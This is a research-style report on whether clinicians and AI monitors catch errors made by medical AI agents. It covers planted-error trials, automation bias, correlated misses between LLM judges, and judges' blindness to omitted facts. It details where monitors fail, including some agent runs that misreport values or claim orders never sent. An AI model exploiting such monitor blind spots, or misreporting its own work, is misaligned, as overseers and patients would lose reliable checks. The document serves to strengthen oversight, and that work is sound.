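A regulator reviews the monitor that a vendor submits, but a hospital may run it differently. After complaints about false alarms, an IT team might raise the alert threshold and cut the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 70%. It might also connect the monitor only to the agent's final message. Ghafouri's judges could not tell correct work from faulty work when they saw only that message. The vendor's approval documents would show neither change. A regulator would need the hospital's settings and the results of testing the monitor on deliberately planted errors, and even the hospital may not have those results.

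Exempt software can also feed a regulated monitor bad information. MHRA guidance quoted by HTN exempts some AI scribes from device regulation if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. If one of these scribes leaves a new antibiotic out of a consultation note, a monitor that reads the note may approve a dangerous increase in spironolactone, even if the monitor works exactly as its manufacturer promised. Investigators who examined only the monitor would find nothing wrong. Some regulated products also get little outside scrutiny, because many manufacturers in the UK declare their own AI software to be in the lowest-risk class.

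General-purpose models are even harder to track. A pharmacist who pastes a list of orders into an ordinary chatbot and asks it to find dosing errors is using it as an AI monitor, even if nobody sold it for that purpose. The EU already requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, but the pharmacist couldn't learn from any of these how many tenfold overdoses the chatbot misses.

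The MHRA plans guidance on general-purpose models inside regulated products, but the pharmacist's chatbot isn't part of one. The agency's planned review of how to judge a product's intended purpose might extend to the chatbot, because Burges Salmon expect the review to consider functionality, design and context of use. Even then, the regulator would have to learn that the pharmacist was using the chatbot, and the hospital's inventory may well not list it.

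## Can clinicians catch the errors that AI systems make?

Most of the arrangements described so far send difficult cases to a clinician. They protect patients only if that clinician notices when the AI is wrong. Researchers usually test this by planting errors in the AI's advice and scoring how clinicians respond.

### Trials with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and described it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation on each. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers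 had put errors into three of the six.

The physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both were offered sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

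The effect is large, but it doesn't show how many errors the physicians caught. One group had correct AI advice on six cases and the other had it on only three. A physician who spotted all three errors and solved those cases alone could still score lower than one who was given the right answers. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups as stronger automation bias, but part of the gap may come from the missing help. A third group with no AI would have separated the two causes.

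Older experiments had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

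*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below its baseline. A lack of correct help therefore can't fully explain the errors clinicians make when the AI is wrong.

A more direct way to count the AI errors that clinicians catch is to have them answer before they see the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and citations from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%) and abandoned it in 17.

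Overall, though, the advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off. But a clinician who improves on average with AI can still be mediocre at catching its errors, and the case for making clinicians the final check depends on that ability.

### Clinicians who did catch errors

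The best evidence in the clinicians' favour comes from cardiology. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with help from the language model, AMIE, and one without. The cardiologist with AMIE could read its completed assessment, ask it questions in a chat window, and look at the original scans and heart tracings, which AMIE had not seen.

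The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses (seven cases). In one, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that the imaging report did not mention. When the cardiologist asked about it, AMIE withdrew the claim. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that overseeing cardiologists "most often" identify hallucinations.

The 6.5% counts only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. If AMIE had hallucinated in 14 cases and they had noticed seven, they would have reported the same figure. However, specialists who did not know which assessments had involved AMIE also looked for clinically significant errors, and found them in 14 of the 107 assisted assessments and 26 of the unassisted ones. Even if AMIE caused the errors in all 14, the cardiologists still did better with it than without it. This is good evidence that AMIE helps cardiologists,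 but weaker evidence that they catch most of its errors.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers examined 1,469 encounters in Kenyan clinics that use a language model. The reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians therefore kept at most 48 of the 115 (42%) out of the notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events attributed to the model. Many harmful recommendations may have done little damage, or the model's good advice may have offset them.

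| Setting | Share of advice that was wrong | How researchers knew | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT trial, Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases | They planted the errors | Scored 14 points lower than with sound advice |
| Mammography reader study | 12 of 40 scans | They planted the errors | Rated 20% to 46% of those scans correctly |
| Dermatology questions | About 1 in 8 | The questions had known answers | Kept a correct answer in 31 of 48 decisions |
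| Cardiology trial | 7 of 107 cases | The overseeing cardiologists reported them | Noticed all seven, by definition |
| Kenyan clinics | 115 of 1,469 encounters | Reviewers examined the records | Let 67 into the final notes |

(The dermatology figure covers the 192 questions that three physicians each rated.)

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another real-world trial, which tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of other physicians. The classifier did barely better than chance, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the test isn't a good way to find rare failures, because a physician who adopted one wrong statement in 50 consultations would hardly change the overall pattern.

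### What separates the results

In the planted-error trials, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and this may have affected the results. But the error rate doesn't explain why the cardiology trial and the Kenyan clinics had different results, since errors were about equally common in both. It is also unclear whether these artificial conditions overstate or understate how many errors clinicians catch. Clinicians who keep meeting bad advice may become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in ordinary work. But radiologists may also take more care with real patients than with test mammograms, where a wrong rating harms nobody.

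Time is one of the four conditions that Van de Sande and colleagues set for real oversight, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, concludes from earlier research that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. The physicians in Pakistan averaged 12.5 minutes a case, a generous amount compared with what a clinician with forty orders waiting would have, and the flawed advice still misled them. Clinicians probably need more time to check AI advice properly, but having it does not guarantee that they will.

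The evidence that expertise helps is clearer. The very experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of those scans wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for accepting wrong advice among more senior trainees. If junior trainees accepted wrong advice half the time, seniors would accept it about 8% of the time. The analysis included only 20 residents, so the exact figure is unreliable. The cardiology trial also used qualified cardiologists working in their own field, while a Kenyan primary-care clinician has to treat patients with all kinds of conditions.

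It may also help if clinicians make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, because they can then notice when the two disagree. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong, so the protection is partial at best. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. A hospital that requires doctors to judge first therefore need not lose the benefit of good advice, but the comparison doesn't establish that those doctors would catch more of the AI's errors.

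Whether clinicians catch an AI's error may depend most on whether the error is visible on the page. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians found circular logic or hallucinations in the AI's displayed reasoning in 50 cases and rejected the final output in 49 of them. Clinicians are evidently willing to overrule an AI once they have seen a fault.

One of AMIE's errors in the cardiology trial was of the kind that is harder to catch. Two tests gave different figures for how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had received treatment between them. AMIE did not have the test dates, and its conclusion was logical without them. The cardiologist found the explanation in the chart, but a reviewer who saw only AMIE's text would have had no reason to check the chart.

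By this standard, the 400 mEq potassium order should be easy to catch, since a clinician who knows the usual dose can see that it is wrong. The spironolactone increase is much harder to catch because the problem is in a letter that the order doesn't mention. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently, so clinicians are likely to check least where errors are hardest to find.

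### Warning lights from a second AI

A monitor might be able to flag errors that clinicians miss. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light next to each recommendation.

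The light was in effect an AI monitor. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the lights scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received the accuracy figure and the lights together, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed. The trial's abstract gives one score for right and wrong advice combined, so physicians may have only rejected more bad recommendations, or they may have also doubted some good ones.

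The difference matters a great deal outside the trial. If the score weights all six cases equally, the overall result could mean that the lights raised scores by about 15 points on each flawed recommendation and had no effect on the sound ones. It could also mean that they raised scores by 20 points on the flawed recommendations and lowered them by five on the sound ones. If the second explanation is right, then in a clinic where 5% of recommendations are wrong, the lights would add an average of one point through the wrong recommendations and subtract nearly five through the right ones. Physicians would then do almost four points worse with the lights, even though the lights improved their scores in the trial.

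A hospital might still want the lights if the errors they helped catch would have done far more harm than the loss of good advice they caused. To decide, it would need separate figures for errors caught and good advice lost.

### What a "passed" mark could do

A green light also signals that somebody has already checked the output. In the hypothetical hospital with 500 harmful outputs a month, an output that the monitor has passed is only about a fifth as likely to be harmful as an unchecked one, so it is sensible, up to a point, for clinicians to spend less effort on it. The danger is that they relax more than the monitor's performance justifies, or assume that the monitor is now responsible.

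None of the trials described here isolates the effect of a pass from a separate AI monitor. The warning-light trial comes close, since a green light is a pass, but its main result combines all three colours. But there are some worrying hints in related evidence.

Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician saw no supporting citation, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they did so in only 8 of 23 (35%). That drop is large enough to take seriously, but the samples are small and the citations weren't randomly assigned, so the questions with plausible-looking citations may also have been harder.

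Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that measured how often clinicians catch cancers that AI misses. Ten NHS breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The AI gave no prompt for these cancers, so the examinations looked like ones it had cleared. The study was small and used a test set with unusually many AI errors. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests how this can happen. When radiology residents' confidence changed but their rating of a mammogram did not, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. The paper describes this as possible "passive reassurance".

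Suppose a monitor's pass mark affected clinicians in the hypothetical hospital as much as the missing prompts affected those readers, and that clinicians stopped everything the monitor flagged. Without a monitor, clinicians catch 71% of the 500 harmful outputs and miss 145. A monitor that catches 80% passes 100. Clinicians then catch only 39% of those 100, so 61 reach patients. Patients are still safer with the monitor, even though it makes clinicians much worse at catching the errors it misses.

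A monitor that catches only half of the harmful outputs passes 250 of them, and about 153 reach patients, slightly more than with no monitor. The break-even point is a sensitivity of about 52%. Ghafouri's six judges all exceeded this when they saw the agent's full work, but a monitor that has drifted, or that a hospital has connected badly, might not. The calculation also assumes that clinicians heed every flag, which is optimistic when most flags are false alarms.

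Hospitals already face a human version of this problem when checking medicines. Before giving a high-risk drug such as insulin, a nurse may ask a colleague to check the dose. In an independent double-check, the colleague works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is often quicker for the first nurse to say "I make it six units, do you agree?", but then the second check is no longer independent. If two nurses each missed 10% of wrong doses, about 10 in 1,000 would get past both, provided they worked independently and one's misses didn't make the other's more likely. If the second nurse agreed without checking three times out of four, about 78 would get past both.

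That example is hypothetical, but there is reason to think that people defer to colleagues as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. This suggests a simple precaution of hiding an AI monitor's verdict until the clinician has made a decision.

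### The trial that would settle it

UCSF has registered a trial that varies how software displays AI advice to clinicians, including misleading advice. It should help designers, but it also uses written cases. To find out whether clinicians can be the final check, researchers need to test them during ordinary shifts, when they have a full queue of orders and errors are rare.

Researchers could randomise clinicians to three arms. The first would review an AI agent's orders without a monitor's verdict, the second would see "passed" or "flagged" beside each order, and the third would see the verdict only after deciding. In all three arms, the researchers would plant errors in about one order in 200, so a clinician who reviews 40 orders a shift would see one roughly every five shifts. A pharmacist outside the trial would hold every planted order before it could reach a patient. The clinicians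 would agree in advance to some testing but wouldn't know when it would happen.

Most of the planted errors would have to be ones the monitor is known to pass, because a pass mark can do harm only on those. The researchers could find them by running a large set of errors through the monitor beforehand, then add some that it flags to keep its verdicts believable. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, each arm would need about 170 errors that the monitor passes. If one order in 200 contains such an error, each arm would need 34,000 orders, or 850 shifts, and somewhat more because clinicians differ in how careful they are. A large health system could do this in a few months.

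The researchers should report the errors the clinician misses, the correct orders the clinician rejects, and the time spent, each separately for orders that the monitor passed and orders that it flagged. If clinicians catch few errors in the first arm, where they see no verdict from the monitor, hospitals should stop counting their signature as a safeguard. If they do well in the first arm but badly in the second, the third will show whether hospitals can fix the problem by changing when the verdict appears on the screen.

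## Do AI monitors miss the same errors as the systems they watch?

The case for having one AI system supervise another depends on whether the two miss the same errors. In the hypothetical hospital with 500 harmful outputs a month, a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% misses 100 of them. A second monitor with the same sensitivity would catch 80 of those 100 only if the errors that got past the first are no harder for it to detect than errors in general.

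Suppose two checks miss shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of all errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *r* is 0, a miss by one check is no clue to whether the other will miss too. When *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is:

*q*₁*q*₂ + *r*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

If two monitors each miss 20% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The 0.04 is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the 0.16*r* is the extra overlap from a tendency to fail together.

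| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Harmful outputs that pass both, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60 |
| 1 | 20% | 100 |

The second monitor takes up about the same staff time in every row. If it wrongly flags 7% of the harmless outputs that the first one passed, staff get nearly 6,500 more false alarms a month. That is about 81 false alarms for each extra harmful output caught when *r* is 0, and about 162 when *r* is 0.5.

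Two monitors' misses can have a correlation of 0.5 even if the monitors share no code or training data, as long as the same errors are hard for both to detect. Suppose 400 of the 500 errors are easy and each monitor catches 95% of them, while 100 are hard and each catches only 20%. Each monitor then has an overall sensitivity of 80%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors would miss one easy error and 64 hard ones, which gives a correlation of about 0.56.

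The formula also applies to an agent and its monitor, because an agent that rereads its own drafts is a check too. Suppose the agent catches half of its errors this way, the monitor would miss 20% of all the agent's errors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The monitor then misses 40% of the errors the agent lets through. A hospital that tested the monitor on a general collection of errors would expect it to catch 80%, but it would catch only 60% of those in this agent's actual output.

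### Planting errors in correct work

The most detailed evidence on what LLM judges miss comes from Ghafouri, who planted eight kinds of error, one of which included the tenfold overdoses. Two agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted 315 tasks in the simulated record system, for a total of 1,260 runs. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The checker verifies, for example, that the agent had the right patient and looked up the required laboratory result before ordering.

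Ghafouri scripted a run from the benchmark's reference solution where no suitable run existed. The resulting set had 193 correct runs, 137 by agents and 56 scripted. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one error each, plus 60 with harmless changes such as reordered fields. Six judges scored every run separately under eight combinations of evidence and instructions.

The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of faulty copies that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0 even though it catches every error. The table gives averages across the six judges when Ghafouri asked them to examine each step.

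| What the judges saw | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

(When Ghafouri asked for an overall verdict instead, judges who saw only the final answer flagged 56% of correct runs.)

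The zero in the first column was inevitable, because a judge cannot tell two runs apart if it receives the same text for both. The zero beside it is more informative because those judges received a different answer, though they had nothing to compare it with.

Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 on misreported values, where the agent cites a value that contradicts what the record system returned. This is probably because the reasoning repeats the wrong value and makes it seem plausible. If so, the agent's error reaches the judge through the evidence, whichever models the two run on. A supervisor like the one in ADVOCATE, which examines the claims behind a proposal, might do better if it read the record before the agent's argument.

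Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge passed the run even though its explanation included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record. More evidence would not have helped in those nine cases, but a fixed rule to flag any contradiction would have.

### Six judges and one set of rules

The checker and the judges had different strengths. The judges' figures here are from the condition in which they saw everything, including the agent's reasoning.

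| Planted error | Copies | Rule checker caught | Average judge caught | Majority of judges caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
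| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

Combining judges helped little. The average judge missed about 16% of errors. If six such judges had missed errors independently, a majority vote would have missed fewer than 6%, but it missed about 13%. Combining all six raised the discrimination score from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to the fact that the judges' mistakes largely overlapped.

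Majority voting caught only 35% of misreported values, while the average judge caught 49%. Voting helps when most judges are right, but when most miss an error, they outvote the judges who caught it. A hospital that adds judges to a panel may therefore catch fewer of the errors that judges find hardest.

Medical training did not make the monitor independent either. MedGemma's discrimination was 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3, Google's general model of the same size.

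The rule-based checker did much better when paired with the judges. Ghafouri reports that the checker and a majority of judges together caught 97% of the 416 planted errors. Alone, the checker missed about 120 and the majority missed about 56. If their misses were independent, about 16 errors would have got past both. About 12 did, so the correlation between their misses was slightly below zero. The judges easily spot wrong codes, which the checker has no rule to catch, and the checker always catches ignored laboratory results, which the judges often overlook.

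### How far to trust the 97%

Ghafouri selected the 193 correct runs partly by requiring that the checker find nothing wrong with them, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Ghafouri gives no false-alarm rate for the combined system. A combined system could catch 97% of errors and still be unusable if it also flagged a third of good orders.

Other figures in the study suggest it would not be that bad. The benchmark's grader accepted 587 of the unmodified agent runs, and the checker flagged only nine of these (1.5%). In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the result that would justify this, so the flags had some basis. But the grader had already removed the difficult runs, and a working hospital has no such grader.

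A bigger concern is that the checker depends on having a rule that matches the error. It looks for the wrong patient, the wrong dose, a missing laboratory check and a claimed order that the agent never placed. Ghafouri planted all of these, and the checker caught every one. Where it had no suitable rule, it caught either 30% of the errors or none. A hospital's rules would also have gaps, and its agents would make some errors that the people writing the rules had not anticipated.

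The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. The only errors that got past both the checker and the majority were misreported values, and roughly one in five of those did. If misreported values made up half of an agent's mistakes instead of a seventh, the two together would catch about 90% of all mistakes.

The study as a whole was also limited to one simulated record system, short tasks and one error at a time. Ghafouri graded potential harm by fixed rules that no clinician reviewed, and only 12 errors fell into the most harmful class. Of the 34 correct runs that involved ordering medication, 32 were scripted, so most of the overdoses appeared in unusually tidy work.

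Ghafouri chose the errors rather than using ones the agent had overlooked, so the study can't show whether a judge shares the agent's blind spots. This is its most important limitation. Ghafouri also tested whether judges were more lenient towards agents from their own model family. Judges caught 10 percentage points fewer errors in runs with those agents, but the difference disappeared after Ghafouri accounted for the type of error, which is mildly reassuring about favouritism.

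The study contains material for such a test. In about a quarter of the 1,260 original runs, or some 315, the agents broke at least one of the checker's rules without Ghafouri introducing an error. The judges scored only the 193 correct runs, the 416 faulty copies and the 60 harmless edits, so nobody knows how many of the agents' own mistakes they would have caught.

### Errors that leave nothing to point at

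In published audits of AI scribes, which write up consultations, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges of clinical notes are near chance at detecting omissions.

Fox and colleagues listed the facts established in each consultation and repaired the clinical note until it contained them. They then made flawed copies by removing one fact, such as an antibiotic allergy, or by adding or altering one. A judge scored each note against the transcript. Their version of paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed copy below the intact note, with ties counting as half. Chance is therefore 0.5, compared with 0 in Ghafouri's version.

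Across eight judge designs, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A hospital would not have the intact version of a note to compare with, and results on single notes were worse. The best of the designs that scored notes from 0 to 10 flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about both missing and false facts flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

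The near-chance scores on omissions came from designs that used a GPT-family judge with no allowance for extended reasoning. Giving one of them a large allowance raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67 in a smaller test set. Its score on added and altered facts rose too, so the gap did not close. Fox and colleagues also repeated two designs with a judge from Google's Gemini family. Both scored about 0.95 on added or altered facts, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of the two caught about a fifth of omissions on single notes with few false alarms, so the choice of model matters somewhat. But a hospital that switched from one company's model to another's would still have a judge that was much weaker on omissions than on added or altered facts.

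The proposed explanation is that an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves the judge no text to check. This also helps explain why Ghafouri's judges caught 95% of skipped laboratory checks, since they probably knew from the task which check to expect.

Human reviewers may fail differently from AI monitors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. They caught omissions and factual mistakes at similar rates, so their misses were not concentrated on the kind of error that scribes make most. The comparison is loose because the physicians were doing a different task.

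A hospital that tests a judge only on false statements can miss its weakness on omissions and overestimate how many errors it will catch. In a separate set of physician-labelled texts with altered facts, one of the judge designs caught 51% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 70% of a scribe's errors were omissions, and the same judge caught about 8% of those and 51% of the rest, it would catch about 21% overall. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines results from two rather different tests.

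Changing the task worked better than changing the wording or adding votes. Fox and colleagues had one system work in separate steps, first listing the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then grading their importance, and then checking whether each was in the note. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms. A single long prompt telling the judge to do all of this itself caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, but still missed nearly two-thirds of omissions. When a full statement of the removed fact remained elsewhere in the note, the single prompt caught four of 57 cases and the system with separate steps caught none.

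The two methods' results also allow a rare estimate of the correlation between LLM-based checks. Of 112 consultations, both methods flagged at least one faulty note in 52, only the long prompt did in 25, only the other method did in seven, and neither did in 28. If their misses were independent, neither method would have flagged a faulty note in about 17 consultations. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.44 between the misses, though this may be somewhat inflated because some consultations had more faulty notes than others, which gave both methods more chances to flag one.

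The weakness on omissions is better supported than the size of the improvement from the proposed fix. The lead author lists a Composo address, and the team's own production judge was among those tested, although it did badly. The method with separate steps resembles the way the team built the benchmark, which could favour it. The physician who sided with that method on all ten disputed notes was also one of the paper's authors.

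### What the reviews found about validation

Ordinary validation may not reveal when an AI judge shares blind spots with the system it checks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which examined 49 studies, describes a "shared ignorance problem". Two models that learned from overlapping text can lack the same knowledge, for example about a rare disease. The judge then approves the other model's error, and anyone who takes their agreement as a sign of quality is falsely reassured.

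The conditions for shared errors are common. In 36 of the 49 studies, the judge came from the GPT family, and in 27 it was the only family used. Only two studies tested whether judges preferred text from their own model or family. Thirteen studies had no human experts, and the median among the others was three experts. None checked whether a judge's performance stayed stable over time, and only one had reached production use.

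These numbers show that researchers rarely look for shared errors, but not that the errors are common. Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate their effect by assuming a correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 6% of cases when their errors are independent and about 11% at that correlation. The 0.6 comes from a finding that language models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. That finding measures how often two wrong models give the same answer, not how often they are wrong on the same cases. The assumption may be reasonable, but none of the studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed measured this correlation for clinical judges.

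*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 134 studies, found better results where researchers had compared judges with experts. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Judges did better with narrow tasks and explicit scoring criteria than with open-ended tasks such as counselling.

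High agreement can hide poor error detection, just as a supervisor could meet ADVOCATE's accuracy target by approving everything. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero for a judge that approved everything. One study in the larger review had a raw agreement of 80% but a kappa of 0.59. In another, a judge validating medical concepts had much lower agreement in the cases where a monitor should be useful, with a kappa of 0.78 on unaltered concepts but only 0.24 on concepts researchers had altered.

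An AI judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%, so a vendor could report either figure as agreement with experts.

Both reviews warn that a judge from the same family as the system it checks may approve that system's characteristic errors. These warnings are not independent evidence, because the larger review bases its warning on earlier work, apparently the smaller review. The larger review adds another possible cause of shared failure, which is that judges sometimes mistake fluent writing for accuracy and good organisation for completeness. Language models write fluent, well-organised text whether or not it is right, so their errors often take the form such a judge is most likely to approve.

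### A judge that shares a model with the system it checks

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge at the Mayo Clinic on an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but sharing a model did not make the judge fail.

The test used 1,285 exchanges with 112 real patients. Two physicians independently classified each exchange, and a third helped settle disagreements. They considered 357 of the assistant's responses incorrect. The judge flagged 322 of these (a sensitivity of 90.2%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct responses (a false-alarm rate of 5.4%). The paper treats a correct response as the positive result, so it reports the 90.2% as specificity. The errors were the assistant's own, so the result is more relevant to this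 question than a high score on planted errors.

Physicians had helped develop the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions, and the judge followed the same decision steps as the physicians who provided the ground truth. It had access to the evidence the assistant had retrieved and to its own knowledge base of approved clinical material. These advantages meant that the judge differed from the assistant in its task and the information it had, if not in the underlying model.

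Some of the errors may also have been easy to spot, because the physicians counted a response as incorrect if the assistant had failed to find an answer, as well as if the response was wrong or incomplete. Collaco and colleagues do not give a breakdown. If half of the 357 were obvious failures and the judge caught them all, its sensitivity on the rest was still a respectable 80% or so.

Because more than a quarter of the responses were incorrect, 87% of the judge's flags were correct. In the hypothetical hospital, where one output in 200 is harmful, only about 8% of the same judge's flags would be correct. The judge reviewed the responses after the fact and did not influence patient care, so the study does not show how well it would protect patients if a hospital had to act on its flags.

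The 35 errors that the judge missed could reveal blind spots it shares with the assistant, but Collaco and colleagues did not review them as a group. They examined the 50 false alarms instead, half of which arose because the judge required a more complete or specific answer than the physicians did. They acknowledge that using the same model family, or overlapping clinical evidence, could have led to correlated errors.

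### Which differences make a monitor more independent

Of the differences between monitor and agent that a hospital can control, a difference in the evidence they see has the best support. Ghafouri's judges went from useless to fairly good when they could see the record system's responses, and the Mayo judge had a source of knowledge that the assistant lacked. A monitor that reads only what the agent retrieved will also lack whatever the agent failed to look up. Even the full record isn't enough if the record is wrong, as with the mislabelled blood sample that misleads both an agent and its monitor. To catch that error, the second check needs information from outside the record, such as a repeat sample.

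Fixed rules are a good second choice for errors that someone can specify in advance. The near-zero correlation between Ghafouri's rules and judges is better than the 0.44 between the two methods for finding omissions, which both use language models. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ghafouri wrote the rules and chose the errors. But rules that recalculate a dose or require a recent laboratory result are inexpensive and fail for different reasons than a language model does.

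Of the three, using a different model family has the weakest support. The errors of six judges from three families still largely overlapped, and the gap between omissions and false statements remained when a Gemini judge replaced a GPT judge. Networks with different architectures also sometimes fail together. On 138 head scans, all five networks in the brain-bleed monitor agreed with the tool's wrong answer. Choosing another family is still sensible because it costs little and may remove some shared gaps in knowledge. But it does not prove that the monitor is independent, and neither does ADVOCATE's requirement that developers build the supervisor separately from the agents.

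### Scoring the same mistakes with a second judge

Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly judges' errors correlate on cases not used to develop the judges, and adding model families until the correlation stops falling. The Mayo data would be a good place to start, because they contain 357 naturally occurring errors that physicians have already identified.

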